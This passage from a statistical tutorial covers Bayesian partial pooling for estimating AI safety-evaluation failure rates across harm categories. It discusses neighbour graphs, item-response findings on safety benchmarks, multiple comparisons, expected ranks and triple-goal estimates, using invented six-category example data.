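| Expert judgement | Experts know which safeguards the categories share | Experts may judge by topic, and they disagree |
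| Embedding similarity | Similar wording leads to similar behaviour | Harmless and harmful requests can look alike |
| Correlated failures in earlier AI systems | The new system resembles the earlier ones | New training can break the pattern |

Siblings in the taxonomy are the easiest neighbours to use because the taxonomy already exists. But a taxonomy may not group categories by how language models fail. AIR-Bench, for example, takes its categories from regulations and company policies. Linking all siblings also makes the amount of pooling depend on family size. In a family of 20, each category has 19 neighbours and a conditional variance of $\sigma^2/19$, compared with $\sigma^2/2$ in a family of three. An evaluator who doesn't want this can divide each link's weight by the number of siblings each category has.

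Shared attributes can connect categories across families. *Workerville* (2026), a safety benchmark of 210 tasks for AI agents, assigns each task to one of 12 scenario categories, such as financial operations (30 tasks) or information retrieval (four tasks). A task can also be labelled with several of nine failure modes, or ways an agent might go wrong. An evaluator could link two scenario categories when many of their tasks share failure modes. These labels describe potential failures rather than observed ones, so the graph wouldn't depend on the results.

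Experts may know facts that appear in neither the taxonomy nor the prompts, such as that one filter covers every request about online crime. It makes sense to have several experts draw graphs separately before anyone sees the results. If three out of four include a link, that link could get a weight of 0.75.

Embeddings are easy to compute and need no experts, but the evidence for them is weak. Google DeepMind's ProEval can use either embeddings or earlier models' scores. Huang and colleagues compared the two by estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rate from 1% of the prompts in each of nine benchmarks. Earlier models' scores gave more accurate estimates on all nine. On seven, the estimates from unadjusted embeddings were less accurate than those from simple random sampling.

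Earlier systems' failures are the most direct evidence about shared causes, but Huang and colleagues found that using an earlier model unlike the target could make the error up to 100 times as large. Their method, ProEval, therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the target's group. If the group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate.

### What 192 models suggest about similarity

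The best evidence on how safety failures go together comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and it estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the probability that model $m$ gives the desired response to prompt $j$ is

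$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones.

They fitted this separately to each benchmark, which gave every model eight abilities. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between many measurements. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

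| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
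| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String matching | Contextual harm |

The five benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests fall under three different factors, although a graph based on topic would link them all. Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, which isn't about harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard has prompts that look much like HarmBench's, but abilities on the two have a strong negative correlation because a model that refuses readily does well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Similarity between categories may therefore depend more on how models behave than on topic.

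The grouping could also come from the graders, because the three factors match the three kinds of grader. Language models graded all four benchmarks under refusal strictness, string matching graded both under contextual harm, and other trained models graded the remaining two. If graders of the same kind make the same mistakes about the same models, the benchmarks would group together even without any shared behaviour. Regrading every response with one grader would help separate the two explanations.

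The number of factors is uncertain too. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. The study also covered eight whole benchmarks, whereas an evaluator would want to link dozens of narrow categories. It gives good reason to doubt a graph based on topic, but it doesn't provide a ready-made replacement.

### From correlated failures to a graph

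Two categories' failure rates can rise and fall together across AI systems and still be very different. Suppose earlier systems failed on about 2% of requests in one category and 20% in another, and systems that were worse than average on one were usually worse on the other. If the two are made neighbours because of this correlation, an ordinary graph prior will pull their estimated failure rates towards each other. A better model includes each category's average logit across earlier systems as an attribute in the regression, and applies the graph prior only to the remaining effect $u_i$. The neighbours then help to predict whether the new system is better or worse than usual.

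Estimating the correlations takes many systems. With ten systems, the estimate of a correlation that is truly zero has a standard error of about 0.33, so many pairs will look related by luck. With 134 systems, the standard error is about 0.09. The real error is larger, because systems from the same developer aren't independent, and 36 of the 192 models in the item-response study came from Alibaba. Noise in the earlier failure rates also pushes the estimated correlations towards zero, which is a serious problem when failures are rare.

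A single evaluation is much worse than ten for estimating which categories are neighbours. *Multitask Learning with Learned Task Relationships* (2025) estimates a graph of related tasks by treating each feature of the tasks' models as an independent sample from the same graph, and its accuracy depends on having many samples. One safety evaluation gives one failure rate per category, which amounts to a single sample.

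### Why the graph shouldn't come from the same results

Linking categories because their raw failure rates look similar in the current evaluation uses the same data twice, once to choose the neighbours and again to estimate the rates. Suppose the true failure rate for fake reviews is 10%. Ten trials would still produce no failures about 35% of the time. If that happened, an evaluator who matched categories by raw rate would link fake reviews to identity fraud, which also had no failures. The 50 identity fraud trials would then count as further evidence that the failure rate for fake reviews is low.

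If the same category had produced three failures, the evaluator would have linked it to credential theft instead, and the pooled estimate would have stayed high. Pooling is supposed to average out errors in the raw rates, but a graph built this way reinforces them. The intervals will also be too narrow, because the model treats the graph as known in advance.

This can happen unintentionally. In *Regularized Small Area Estimation with Graph Laplacian Benchmarking priors*, Fúquene-Patiño and Betancourt (2026) link Colombian municipalities by similarity instead of borders. They say the similarities are based on both outside information and the direct estimates, but their algorithm computes them from outside information alone. Anyone adapting the method should follow the algorithm.

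Results from earlier systems are safer to use, but they aren't fully independent if every system answered the same ten prompts. An unusually easy set would lower a category's failure rate for all of them.

### Setting the weights

Similarity is usually a matter of degree, so it often makes sense to give links different weights. If the link between credential theft and payment fraud had a weight of 0.25 instead of 1, the estimate for credential theft would fall to 7.1% rather than 5.7%.

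For embeddings, a common choice is

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/s^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings and $s$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Kimura uses this formula with the median distance between linked classes as $s$, and links each class to its four or eight nearest neighbours. On a set of images with 100 classes, the method reduced the total error in the estimated class frequencies from 0.71, for the best competing method, to 0.22.

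That result is weaker evidence for using a graph than it seems. Kimura set the true frequencies by each class's position in a numbered list, so there was no particular reason for similar classes to be equally common. The main comparison is with four methods that give only point estimates, and it leaves out the same Bayesian model without its graph. The gain may therefore come largely from handling uncertainty better, or from the model's other use of the graph, which is to smooth the classifier's error rates.

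Fúquene-Patiño and Betancourt also start from nearest neighbours, and increase the number of neighbours until the whole graph is connected. This is convenient but risky for task categories. In the six-category example, it would force at least one link between technical attacks and fraud, even if their failures have nothing in common. It would also give neighbours to a category that resembles no other.

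Their way of combining sources is more useful. They build a separate graph from each kind of information, represent each one as a matrix $L_j$, and take the weighted average

$$L = \sum_j q_j L_j, \qquad q_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j q_j = 1.$$

An evaluator could combine neighbour graphs based on a taxonomy, shared attributes and correlations from earlier systems. In estimates of average household size, combining graphs generally reduced the uncertainty calculated by the model compared with using a single graph, but this does not mean the estimates were closer to the truth.

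Another option is to use one source of information to find candidate neighbours and another to decide how much to trust them. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) does this when predicting how often a prompt will succeed at a new task. It finds similar earlier tasks with embeddings, builds a mixture of beta priors from results on those tasks, and adjusts the strength of each prior according to similarity in performance.

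### Letting the data cut links

An evaluator can also let the model remove links that don't fit. In disease mapping this is called *boundary detection*, because it looks for borders where the risk changes sharply. One approach gives each link an on/off switch with its own prior probability, then averages the results over many possible graphs. Averaging avoids the double-counting problem described above, which would return if the model chose the best graph and treated it as known.

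A single pair of rates provides very little evidence about whether two categories should be linked. Credential theft and payment fraud have raw rates of 20% and 2%, so the wrong link between them should be one of the easiest to detect. But with $\sigma = 0.73$ and the normal approximation, the observed difference is only about 1.5 times as probable if their effects are independent as it is if they have a correlation of 0.5. If the evaluator started with even odds, the probability that the link should be removed would rise to 60%. Even with 20 failures in 100 trials for credential theft, the ratio of the two probabilities would be only 2.7.

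Switches are more useful when many categories or several AI systems share the same graph. With only a few categories, the posterior for each switch will stay close to its prior, so the evaluator's original judgement still determines the result.

### Structured priors on survey categories

Survey researchers have used similar priors for categories that aren't geographic. In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) studied a method that fits a hierarchical model to survey answers and then reweights the results to match the population. They asked whether linking neighbouring age groups would reduce bias when a survey reached too many or too few older people.

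They simulated surveys with 12 age groups and compared three priors for the age effects. The first treated the groups as independent. The second was autoregressive and centred each group's effect on a fraction of the previous group's. The third was a random walk, which is an intrinsic CAR prior on a graph that links each age group to the next. They ran 200 simulations for each setting and varied the expected share of older people in the sample from 5% to 82%.

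The random-walk prior generally had the least bias. Its advantage was usually a few percentage points, but reached nearly 10 points for middle-aged groups when the survey had only 100 respondents and most were old. The differences shrank in larger samples. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three and six age groups, they saw no significant difference between the priors. A structured prior may therefore not help much in an evaluation with six categories, even if its graph is correct.

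They also tested BYM2 on 52 areas of Massachusetts. They first generated the true rates from a spatially smooth model, so the graph was correct by construction. When areas near Boston were over-represented, BYM2 reduced bias by more than 10% compared with independent effects, and its intervals were about as wide. When they instead generated rates with no spatial pattern, BYM2 gave almost the same estimates as independent effects. As in the Sardinian simulations, an irrelevant graph had little effect on BYM2's estimates when there were enough areas.

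A 2026 blog post, *Survey Statistics*, asks whether the paper skipped this check for age. The 2019 version of the paper states that a structured prior had not been tested on a category with no apparent structure. The check matters more for the random walk, which has no equivalent of $\phi$ to remove the dependence between neighbours. All three of the paper's simulated age patterns were also smooth curves, which suits a prior that links adjacent ages.

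The 2019 version also analyses a real survey of 24,387 people about same-sex marriage. With 12 age groups, the choice of prior noticeably changed the estimate only for the oldest group, which had few respondents. With 48 or 72 groups, the structured priors gave smoother estimates and narrower intervals. The true level of support in each group is unknown, so these results don't show that the estimates were more accurate.

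Age groups have an order that everyone agrees on. A few features of safety tests, such as the severity of a request or the length of a conversation, are also ordered, and a random walk would be reasonable for those. Most task categories have no agreed order, so the evaluator has to justify the graph that defines which categories are neighbours, as well as the prior.

### Testing the graph

A graph should at least predict better than independent effects. Comparing it with random graphs is also necessary, because any graph can improve predictions just by increasing the amount of pooling. An evaluator can test both:

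1. Fix the graph before looking at the results.
2. Hold back some trials from each category and fit the model to the rest.
3. Score the predictions for the held-back trials.
4. Repeat with independent effects, and then with the category names shuffled around the same graph many times.

If a model with the real graph does better than one with independent effects, but no better than models with shuffled graphs, the choice of neighbours isn't helping. Shuffling changes only which categories are neighbours, and keeps the number of links and the shape of the graph the same.

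Six categories have too few failures for a useful held-out test, but we can try a simpler one. We take the estimates pooled towards 5%, which don't depend on the graph, and add up the squared differences in logits between linked categories. A low total means neighbours have similar rates. There are 90 ways to arrange the six categories on the original graph. The team's arrangement has a total of 2.0, the seventh lowest, against an average of 4.0.

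The six arrangements that rank higher all keep the same two families and only move the link between them. The results therefore give some support for separating technical attacks from fraud, but none for choosing phishing and identity fraud as the link. The support for the families is also weak, because six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, and the intended split would rank first by chance one time in ten.

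A stronger test uses earlier systems with thousands of trials per category. An evaluator can draw ten trials from each category, fit the competing models, and compare each model's estimates with the failure rates in the full data. Kawano and colleagues did much the same for phi-4.

### Why few categories reveal little about $\phi$

The small number of failures isn't the only reason that a few categories say little about the mixing proportion $\phi$.

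If the team knew all six true failure rates exactly, removing the overall average from their logits would leave five independent contrasts. These all have the same variance when $\phi = 0$, but when $\phi = 1$, the original graph implies that one contrast, roughly the gap between technical attacks and fraud, has about seven times the average variance of the other four. The information about $\phi$ therefore comes mostly from comparing the square of that contrast with the average square of the other four.

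Random variation can easily hide a sevenfold difference in such a small comparison. Even if $\phi$ were 1, a standard variance-ratio test at the 5% level would detect the graph only about 37% of the time. Sampling error in real failure rates makes detection harder still. More trials can remove this error without adding contrasts. To add contrasts, an evaluator could include more categories or fit several AI systems together with a shared $\phi$, since each system provides another set.

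### Use in safety evaluation

As of December 2026, no published safety evaluation appears to have used a CAR prior over task categories. Most existing work looks for similarity between individual prompts, including ProEval and the clustering method from Llewellyn and colleagues. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) investigates whether a graph of similar prompts can identify prompts that pass a few runs but would fail if repeated many times.

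*FailureScope* (2026) comes closer to learning a graph from failures. It groups 2,664 tasks by how language models perform on them and tests whether the groups predict failures in models left out of the grouping. The tasks cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, but the same design would suit hazard categories. An evaluator could build the graph from all but one of the earlier systems, then check whether it improves failure rate estimates for the system left out.

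## Comparing and ranking categories after shrinkage

Pooling can change which of two categories looks riskier. In the invented data, fake reviews had no failures in 10 trials and payment fraud had 3 in 150. Pooling every category towards 5% makes fake reviews look riskier, with an estimated failure rate of 4.0% against 2.6% for payment fraud. Pooling each category towards the mean of its family reverses the order, with fake reviews at 1.2% and payment fraud at 1.9%.

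Ten trials are too few to establish the order of the categories, so the order depends on the prior, and a ranked list of pooled estimates doesn't show this. To see how uncertain the order is, we have to use the posterior to calculate the probability that one category has a higher failure rate than another.

### Comparing two categories

Each Markov chain Monte Carlo draw contains a plausible failure rate for every category. To compare credential theft with phishing:

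1. Take one draw and subtract the phishing rate from the credential theft rate.
2. Repeat this for every draw.
3. The share of positive differences estimates the probability that credential theft has the higher failure rate. The middle 95% of the differences is a credible interval for the gap.

Both rates must come from the same draw. If a family's average is uncertain, for example, the rates of all the categories in that family rise and fall together from draw to draw. Much of that uncertainty cancels in the difference between two of those rates, and mixing draws would add it back.

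With a fixed beta prior the posteriors are independent, and there is an exact formula. If $X$ has a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, $Y$ has a Beta($c$, $d$) distribution and $a$ is a whole number, then

$$\Pr(X > Y) = \sum_{i=0}^{a-1} \binom{b+i-1}{i}\frac{B(c+i,\; b+d)}{B(c,\, d)}.$$

With a prior mean of 5% and $k = 40$, the posterior is Beta(4, 46) for credential theft and Beta(9, 131) for phishing. The four terms are 0.071, 0.159, 0.200 and 0.187, which add up to a probability of only 62% that credential theft has the higher rate, even though its raw rate is almost three times as high.

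| Prior | Probability that credential theft fails more often than phishing |
|---|---|
| Separate flat priors, no pooling | 94% |
| $k = 20$ | 69% |
| $k = 40$ | 62% |
| $k = 160$ | 51% |

The 94% assumes a flat prior, which treats enormous true values as just as plausible as small ones. The blog post *Good advice can do you bad* (2016) gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose a measurement has a standard error of 1 and comes out at 1, which is well within the range of pure noise. Under a flat prior, the probability that the true value is positive is 84%, so the analyst should be willing to bet on it at five to one. If true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is only 67%.

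With the common prior, the same calculation gives a 64% chance that fake reviews have a higher failure rate than payment fraud. The chance falls to 26% with the family means, and neither figure justifies a firm ranking.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Many evaluators compare categories by checking whether their intervals overlap. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a version of this check for comparing AI systems. Under their rule, two systems perform differently if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and are equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Any other overlap is inconclusive.

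The first part of the rule is too strict. Suppose two estimates both have a standard error of $s$. Their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are more than $2 \times 1.96s = 3.92s$ apart. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so a gap of $2.77s$ is enough for a 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for independent averages. The p-value is about 0.01 when two 95% intervals just touch, and about 0.05 when they overlap by about half the length of one arm.

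Suppose a system fails on 50 of 1,000 trials in one category and 75 of 1,000 in another. With the usual prior, the intervals are 3.8% to 6.4% and 5.9% to 9.1%. They overlap, so the result is inconclusive under the rule, yet there is a 99% probability that the second category has the higher failure rate.

The equivalence part is worse, because a wide interval can contain many others. In the six-category example, the interval for fake reviews (0.5% to 11%) contains those for malware (3.2% to 9.1%) and payment fraud (0.9% to 5.3%), so fake reviews are equivalent to both under the rule. But malware has a higher failure rate than payment fraud with probability 96%, so the three can hardly all be equivalent. The rule also makes equivalence easier to establish with less data, since fewer trials mean a wider interval.

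An evaluator who wants to claim that two categories have equivalent failure rates should first choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller. For fake reviews and payment fraud, the probability that the rates are within two percentage points of each other is only about 55%.

### Pooling and multiple comparisons

Six categories make 15 pairs, the 12 hazards in AILuminate make 66, and the 314 finest-grained categories in AIR-Bench make 49,141. With so many comparisons, some raw differences will look convincing by chance. Classical corrections require stronger evidence for each comparison. The Bonferroni correction, for instance, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, which widens every interval without changing the estimates.

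Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that a hierarchical model makes correcting for multiple comparisons mostly unnecessary. They doubt that two groups ever have exactly the same true value, so they care less about rejecting a true hypothesis of "no difference" than about getting the direction of a difference wrong. Partial pooling helps prevent that error by moving the estimates closer together.

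The algebra is short. Suppose all categories have the same sampling variance, and let $w$ be the weight on a category's own data. Pooling multiplies the estimated difference between two categories by $w$, but multiplies the standard deviation of that difference only by $\sqrt{w}$. The ratio of the two, the z-score, is therefore multiplied by

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w}} = \sqrt{w}.$$

With $w = 20\%$, a raw z-score of 2.5 falls to 1.1 and no longer looks like evidence of a difference, while with $w = 95\%$ it hardly changes. The correction is strong when the categories seem alike, which is when false alarms are most likely, and weak when they clearly differ.

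Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on the study of SAT coaching in eight schools. They generated true effects for the schools 1,000 times, added noise of the size found in the real study, and compared all 28 pairs of schools each time.

| Spread of true effects | Analysis | Pairs declared different | Of these, correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate | 7% | 63% |
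| 5 points | Partially pooled | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Partially pooled | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the separate analysis declared at least one difference in 47% of the simulations and the pooled analysis in 5%.

In a simulation by Gelman and colleagues, pooling reduced the share of pairs declared different in the right direction (third column) from about 4.4% to 0.4% with the smaller spread, and from about 10% to 3% with the larger one. They write that pooling doesn't reduce the power to detect real differences in the way that many traditional corrections do, a claim that holds up better when groups differ a lot. When they compared average mathematics scores across US states, the pooled analysis supported more confident comparisons than a standard correction did. Failure rates with few trials per category are more like the schools data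 than the states data, so a safety evaluator should expect pooling to leave many real differences undeclared.

### When the protection fails

The argument depends on the model, in which Gelman and colleagues assume that groups are exchangeable. They say that an evaluator who knows in advance that some groups should have higher values must put that into the model. For example, they wouldn't treat the 120 combinations of two sexes, four racial groups, three treatments and five outcomes as exchangeable. The protection also depends on the between-category spread, $\sigma$. If the prior on $\sigma$ favours values that are far too large, $w$ is close to one and the analysis offers about as much protection as separate estimates.

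HiBayES needs no correction because it shrinks the category estimates. Luettgau and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that it estimates all the parameters at once in a single model. But a single model with a separate flat prior for each category also does this, and it would still give the 94% above.

Unequal trial counts can make a hierarchical model report false differences between categories too often. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, simulated 201,600 datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, gave a few pairs of groups the same true average, and counted how often a hierarchical model declared at least one of those pairs different. More pooling lowered this error rate. But when pooling was weak to moderate and sample sizes were unequal, even slightly, the rate could exceed the intended 5%.

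A likely reason is that pooling moves the estimates for small categories further than those for large ones. Suppose two categories both have a true failure rate of 20%, and the results match it, with 2 failures in 10 trials and 40 in 200. With our usual prior, shrinkage alone makes the estimates differ, at 8.0% and 17.5%, and the model gives a 97% probability that the second category fails more often.

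Gelman and colleagues might fairly reply that true rates are never exactly equal, and that two categories with a true rate of 20% would be very rare under a prior centred on 5%. But categories with unusually high rates matter most in a safety evaluation, and trial counts in such evaluations are rarely equal.

Ogle and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of pooling with an index based on the effective number of parameters:

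$$\frac{p_{\text{separate}} - p_{\text{partial}}}{p_{\text{separate}} - p_{\text{complete}}}.$$

The pooling index is 0 with no pooling and 1 with complete pooling. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the simpler models had 10.0 effective parameters without pooling and 7.2 with it. If complete pooling would leave about two, one baseline and one effect, the index is about (10.0 − 7.2) / (10.0 − 2) = 0.35. An evaluator who gets a similar value from very unequal categories shouldn't assume that the model has corrected for multiple comparisons.

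### Why pooled estimates are too close together

Raw rates are more spread out than the true rates, and pooled estimates have the opposite problem. The variance of the true rates splits into two parts:

$$\text{variance of true rates} = \text{variance of posterior means} + \text{average posterior variance}.$$

The posterior means vary less across categories than the true failure rates do. If every category has the same sampling variance, the standard deviation of the posterior means is $\sqrt{w}$ times that of the true rates, where $w$ is the weight each posterior mean gives to the category's raw rate. The standard deviation of the raw rates is $1/\sqrt{w}$ times that of the true rates.

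If $w = 20\%$ and 10% of the true values exceed a cut-off, then under the normal model about 28% of the raw values exceed it, but only 0.2% of the posterior means do. Someone who used the posterior means to count the dangerous categories would therefore find almost none.

In the six-category example, the pooled estimates have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the raw rates. The joint posterior implies a standard deviation of about 3 points for the true rates.

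The shape of the shared distribution also affects comparisons between categories. A tutorial from the developers of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, analyses the batting averages of the 18 baseball players in two ways. With a beta prior, the estimates range from 0.22 to 0.32. With a normal prior on the logit scale, they range from 0.24 to 0.29. Both models are reasonable, but the gap between the best and worst players is twice as large with the beta prior.

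### Small categories drop out of the ranking

If all the categories had the same number of trials, pooling towards a common mean would pull the estimates together without changing their order. With unequal numbers, it moves the categories with few trials towards the middle of the ranking.

Gelman and Price quantified this effect in a radon example. The counties with the fewest measured homes were the most likely to pass a cut-off based on raw averages. Shrinkage reverses this bias. If the cut-off instead selects the top tenth by posterior mean, their formula gives a county with one measured home about a 2% chance of passing and a county with 261 about a 13% chance.

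They found the same reversal in simulated cancer rates for 3,082 US counties, generated independently of population. The average county had 80,000 people. Counties highlighted for high raw rates averaged 16,000, and those highlighted for high posterior means averaged 190,000. Adding spatial structure to the model doesn't remove the problem, because some counties still have more data than others. For the same reason, linking task categories in a neighbour graph won't remove it either.

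Their warning about uniform areas is especially relevant to safety. Counties with few measurements all look close to average on the pooled map, even if some of them have very high radon levels. Similarly, if the categories in a family have only ten trials each, their estimated failure rates will all look close to average, and a reader may conclude that none of them is dangerous when there is too little data to tell.

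Gelman and Price tried several alternatives. Ranking counties by the probability that they exceed a chosen level still favours certain sample sizes, depending on the level. A standardised score removes the bias for continuous measurements, but it does not estimate the quantity of interest.

The only method that worked was to make several maps, each from a single draw from the joint posterior, and highlight the top tenth of counties on each. A county with no data is then highlighted on about a tenth of the maps. If the model is right, a county's chance of being highlighted, averaged over the data it might have produced, doesn't depend on its sample size. Gelman and Price admit that several different maps of the same thing would confuse most readers, and that they know of no satisfactory map for general use.

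### Expected ranks and the probability of being worst

Evaluators have an easier task, because they can summarise the draws in a table. In each draw we rank the six categories from the highest failure rate to the lowest. The average of a category's ranks is its *expected rank*, which we can also get from the pairwise probabilities:

$$\text{expected rank of } i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i}\Pr(p_j > p_i).$$

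The share of draws in which a category comes first is its probability of being the worst. The table uses the common prior.

| Category | Failures / trials | Pooled estimate | Expected rank | Probability of being worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: credential theft | 2 / 10 | 8.0% | 2.0 | 50% |
| B: phishing | 7 / 100 | 6.4% | 2.3 | 25% |
| A: malware | 12 / 200 | 5.8% | 2.6 | 15% |
| F: fake reviews | 0 / 10 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 9% |
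| D: payment fraud | 3 / 150 | 2.6% | 4.9 | under 1% |
| E: identity fraud | 0 / 50 | 2.2% | 5.2 | 1% |

The expected ranks put the categories in the same order as the pooled estimates, but they represent the gaps more accurately. The top three are within 0.6 ranks of each other, so the order among them means very little. A category with no data would have an expected rank of 3.5, the middle of the list.

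*Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2003) compared several ways of estimating ranks, including some designed to identify the units above a percentile cut-off. Ranks that minimise squared error, which are based on expected ranks, performed very well across a broad range of goals, even though they don't target a cut-off.

The probability of being worst is a different measure, and it increases with uncertainty about a category's failure rate. Fake reviews had no failures but have a 9% chance of being the worst category, while payment fraud has almost no chance even though it had three failures. Fake reviews also have about a 20% chance of being the safest.

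Rankings of medical treatments can be similarly uncertain. *Comparison of anti-malarial drug efficacy in the treatment of uncomplicated malaria* ranks 13 treatments, and the one most likely to be the worst has only a 48% probability of being so. The treatment with the second-highest probability of being the worst (30%) also ties for the second-highest probability of being the best (11%), so its rank is very uncertain. A high probability of being the worst may therefore mean that a category is dangerous or that it hasn't been tested adequately. The number of trials helps distinguish the two.

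### Triple-goal estimates

An evaluator may want a single set of numbers that gives good estimates for individual categories, puts them in a sensible order and has the right spread. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, point out that posterior means are the best choice for the first purpose under squared error but can do badly at the other two. Their alternative works in three steps:

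1. Average the posterior distributions of all the categories. This gives an estimate of how the true rates are distributed.
2. With $N$ categories, take $N$ evenly spaced percentiles of that average distribution. For six categories these are the 8th, 25th, 42nd, 58th, 75th and 92nd.
3. Give the highest value to the category with the worst expected rank, the next highest to the second worst, and so on.

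For our six categories, the method gives 9.2% for credential theft, 6.6% for phishing, 5.1% for malware, 3.7% for fake reviews, 2.4% for payment fraud and 1.2% for identity fraud. The standard deviation of these estimates is 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the posterior means, so the method recovers most of the spread that the posterior means lack.

The triple-goal method makes individual estimates somewhat less accurate. Malware has 200 trials, a raw rate of 6.0% and a posterior mean of 5.8%, but its triple-goal estimate is 5.1% because the method assigns that value to the third-ranked category. With many categories, the percentiles are closer together, so these distortions are smaller.

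*Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2006) argues that a single set of estimates that does well on all three goals makes a performance report clearer and more credible. That seems right for a chart of hundreds of categories, where readers will look at the overall pattern regardless of the caption. But a decision about one hazard should be based on that hazard's own posterior. The R function *triple_goal*, documented by Lockwood, returns posterior means, triple-goal estimates and expected ranks together, so an evaluator can easily report more than one.

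### Comparing two AI systems with unequal trials

Shrinkage can also make systems with the same observed failure rate look different. Suppose two chatbots both fail on 20% of credential theft requests, the first on 2 of 10 and the second on 20 of 100. With the same prior, their estimates are 8.0% and 15.7%, so the second looks about twice as dangerous only because it was tested on more requests.

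Pooling can reverse the ranking of two systems. If the first fails on 3 of 10 requests and the second on 15 of 100, their raw failure rates are 30% and 15%, but their pooled estimates are 10.0% and 12.1%. A developer who expected a bad result in some category could therefore lower the published estimate by running fewer trials there.

Gelman and colleagues analysed an educational programme for premature infants at eight sites, then refitted the model with different amounts of data from one site. In one version they cut that site's sample from 138 children to a random 30, and in another they expanded it to 300 by resampling. The amount of shrinkage in that site's estimate changed drastically.

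AI evaluations often have unequal sample sizes. When Luettgau and colleagues compared four models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, they had 4,664 results for o3-mini and only 789 for GPT-4.5-preview.

Fitting a separate hierarchical model to each system adds another source of false differences, because each system's estimates then shrink toward its own prior mean. If two systems each fail two of ten credential-theft trials, the estimated failure rate is 5.6% for a system that averages 2% in other categories and 12% for one that averages 10%. Both estimates may be sensible predictions, but the credential-theft results are identical, so they aren't evidence that one system is worse at refusing such requests.

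It is better to put both systems in one model. For system $s$ and category $i$,

$$\text{logit}(p_{si}) = \mu + a_s + u_i + e_{si},$$

where $a_s$ is the system's overall effect, $u_i$ is the category's effect on both systems, and $e_{si}$ is what is special about the combination. The evaluator can then compare the two systems' rates in each joint draw. This still shrinks $e_{si}$ more for the system with fewer trials, so the best protection is to run both systems on the same prompts the same number of times. If that's no longer possible, the evaluator can cut the larger dataset down at random to match the smaller one, refit the model, and repeat this several times. A difference that disappears came from the trial counts, from the extra precision of the larger dataset, or from both, and in any of those cases it needs more data.

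Equal sample sizes don't help much if they are small. *How reliable is language model micro-benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether small sets of questions rank language models in the same order as the full accuracy benchmark. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 51% of the comparisons among 8-billion-parameter models were unlikely to be preserved. It often took as many as 250 questions to rank models of similar ability consistently, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialised selection methods.

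### How to report comparisons

A results table should give failures and trials for every category next to the pooled estimate and its interval, so readers can see which estimates come mostly from the prior. Listing the categories in taxonomy order avoids implying a ranking. Wolbers and colleagues recommend that clinical trial reports routinely include pooled estimates in charts of patient subgroups. In their simulations, pooling reduced the average squared error and was more efficient at identifying a subgroup in which the drug didn't work. That evidence concerns treatment effects, but the case for showing pooled estimates is the same for failure rates.

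If a comparison matters, the report should state the difference, its interval and the probability that it is in the stated direction, and say how much these depend on the prior. For credential theft and phishing, this could read:

Credential theft had 2 failures in 10 trials and phishing had 7 in 100. After pooling, the estimated failure rate is 1.6 percentage points higher for credential theft (95% interval −6 to 11). The probability that credential theft has the higher failure rate is 62%, and ranges from 51% to 69% under other plausible priors.

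The evaluator should choose the important comparisons before seeing the results, or else report how many pairs they examined. If readers need a ranking, it is better to give each category's expected rank and its probability of being worst than a position from one to six. Categories that the data can't separate should share a position, as credential theft, phishing and malware would here.

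## Detecting a dangerous category that pooling could hide

Pooling is least accurate for categories with extreme failure rates, and a safety evaluation most needs to find the ones with extremely high rates. Suppose the chatbot really does fail on 20% of credential theft requests. With a prior mean of 5% and $k = 40$, the expected estimate after $n$ trials is

$$\frac{0.2n + 2}{n + 40}.$$

The model's estimated failure rate for the most dangerous category is 8% after ten trials, and it doesn't pass 15% until the team has run more than 80. Pooling pulls the estimate down towards the rates of the safer categories, most strongly when there are few trials.

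### Exceedance probabilities

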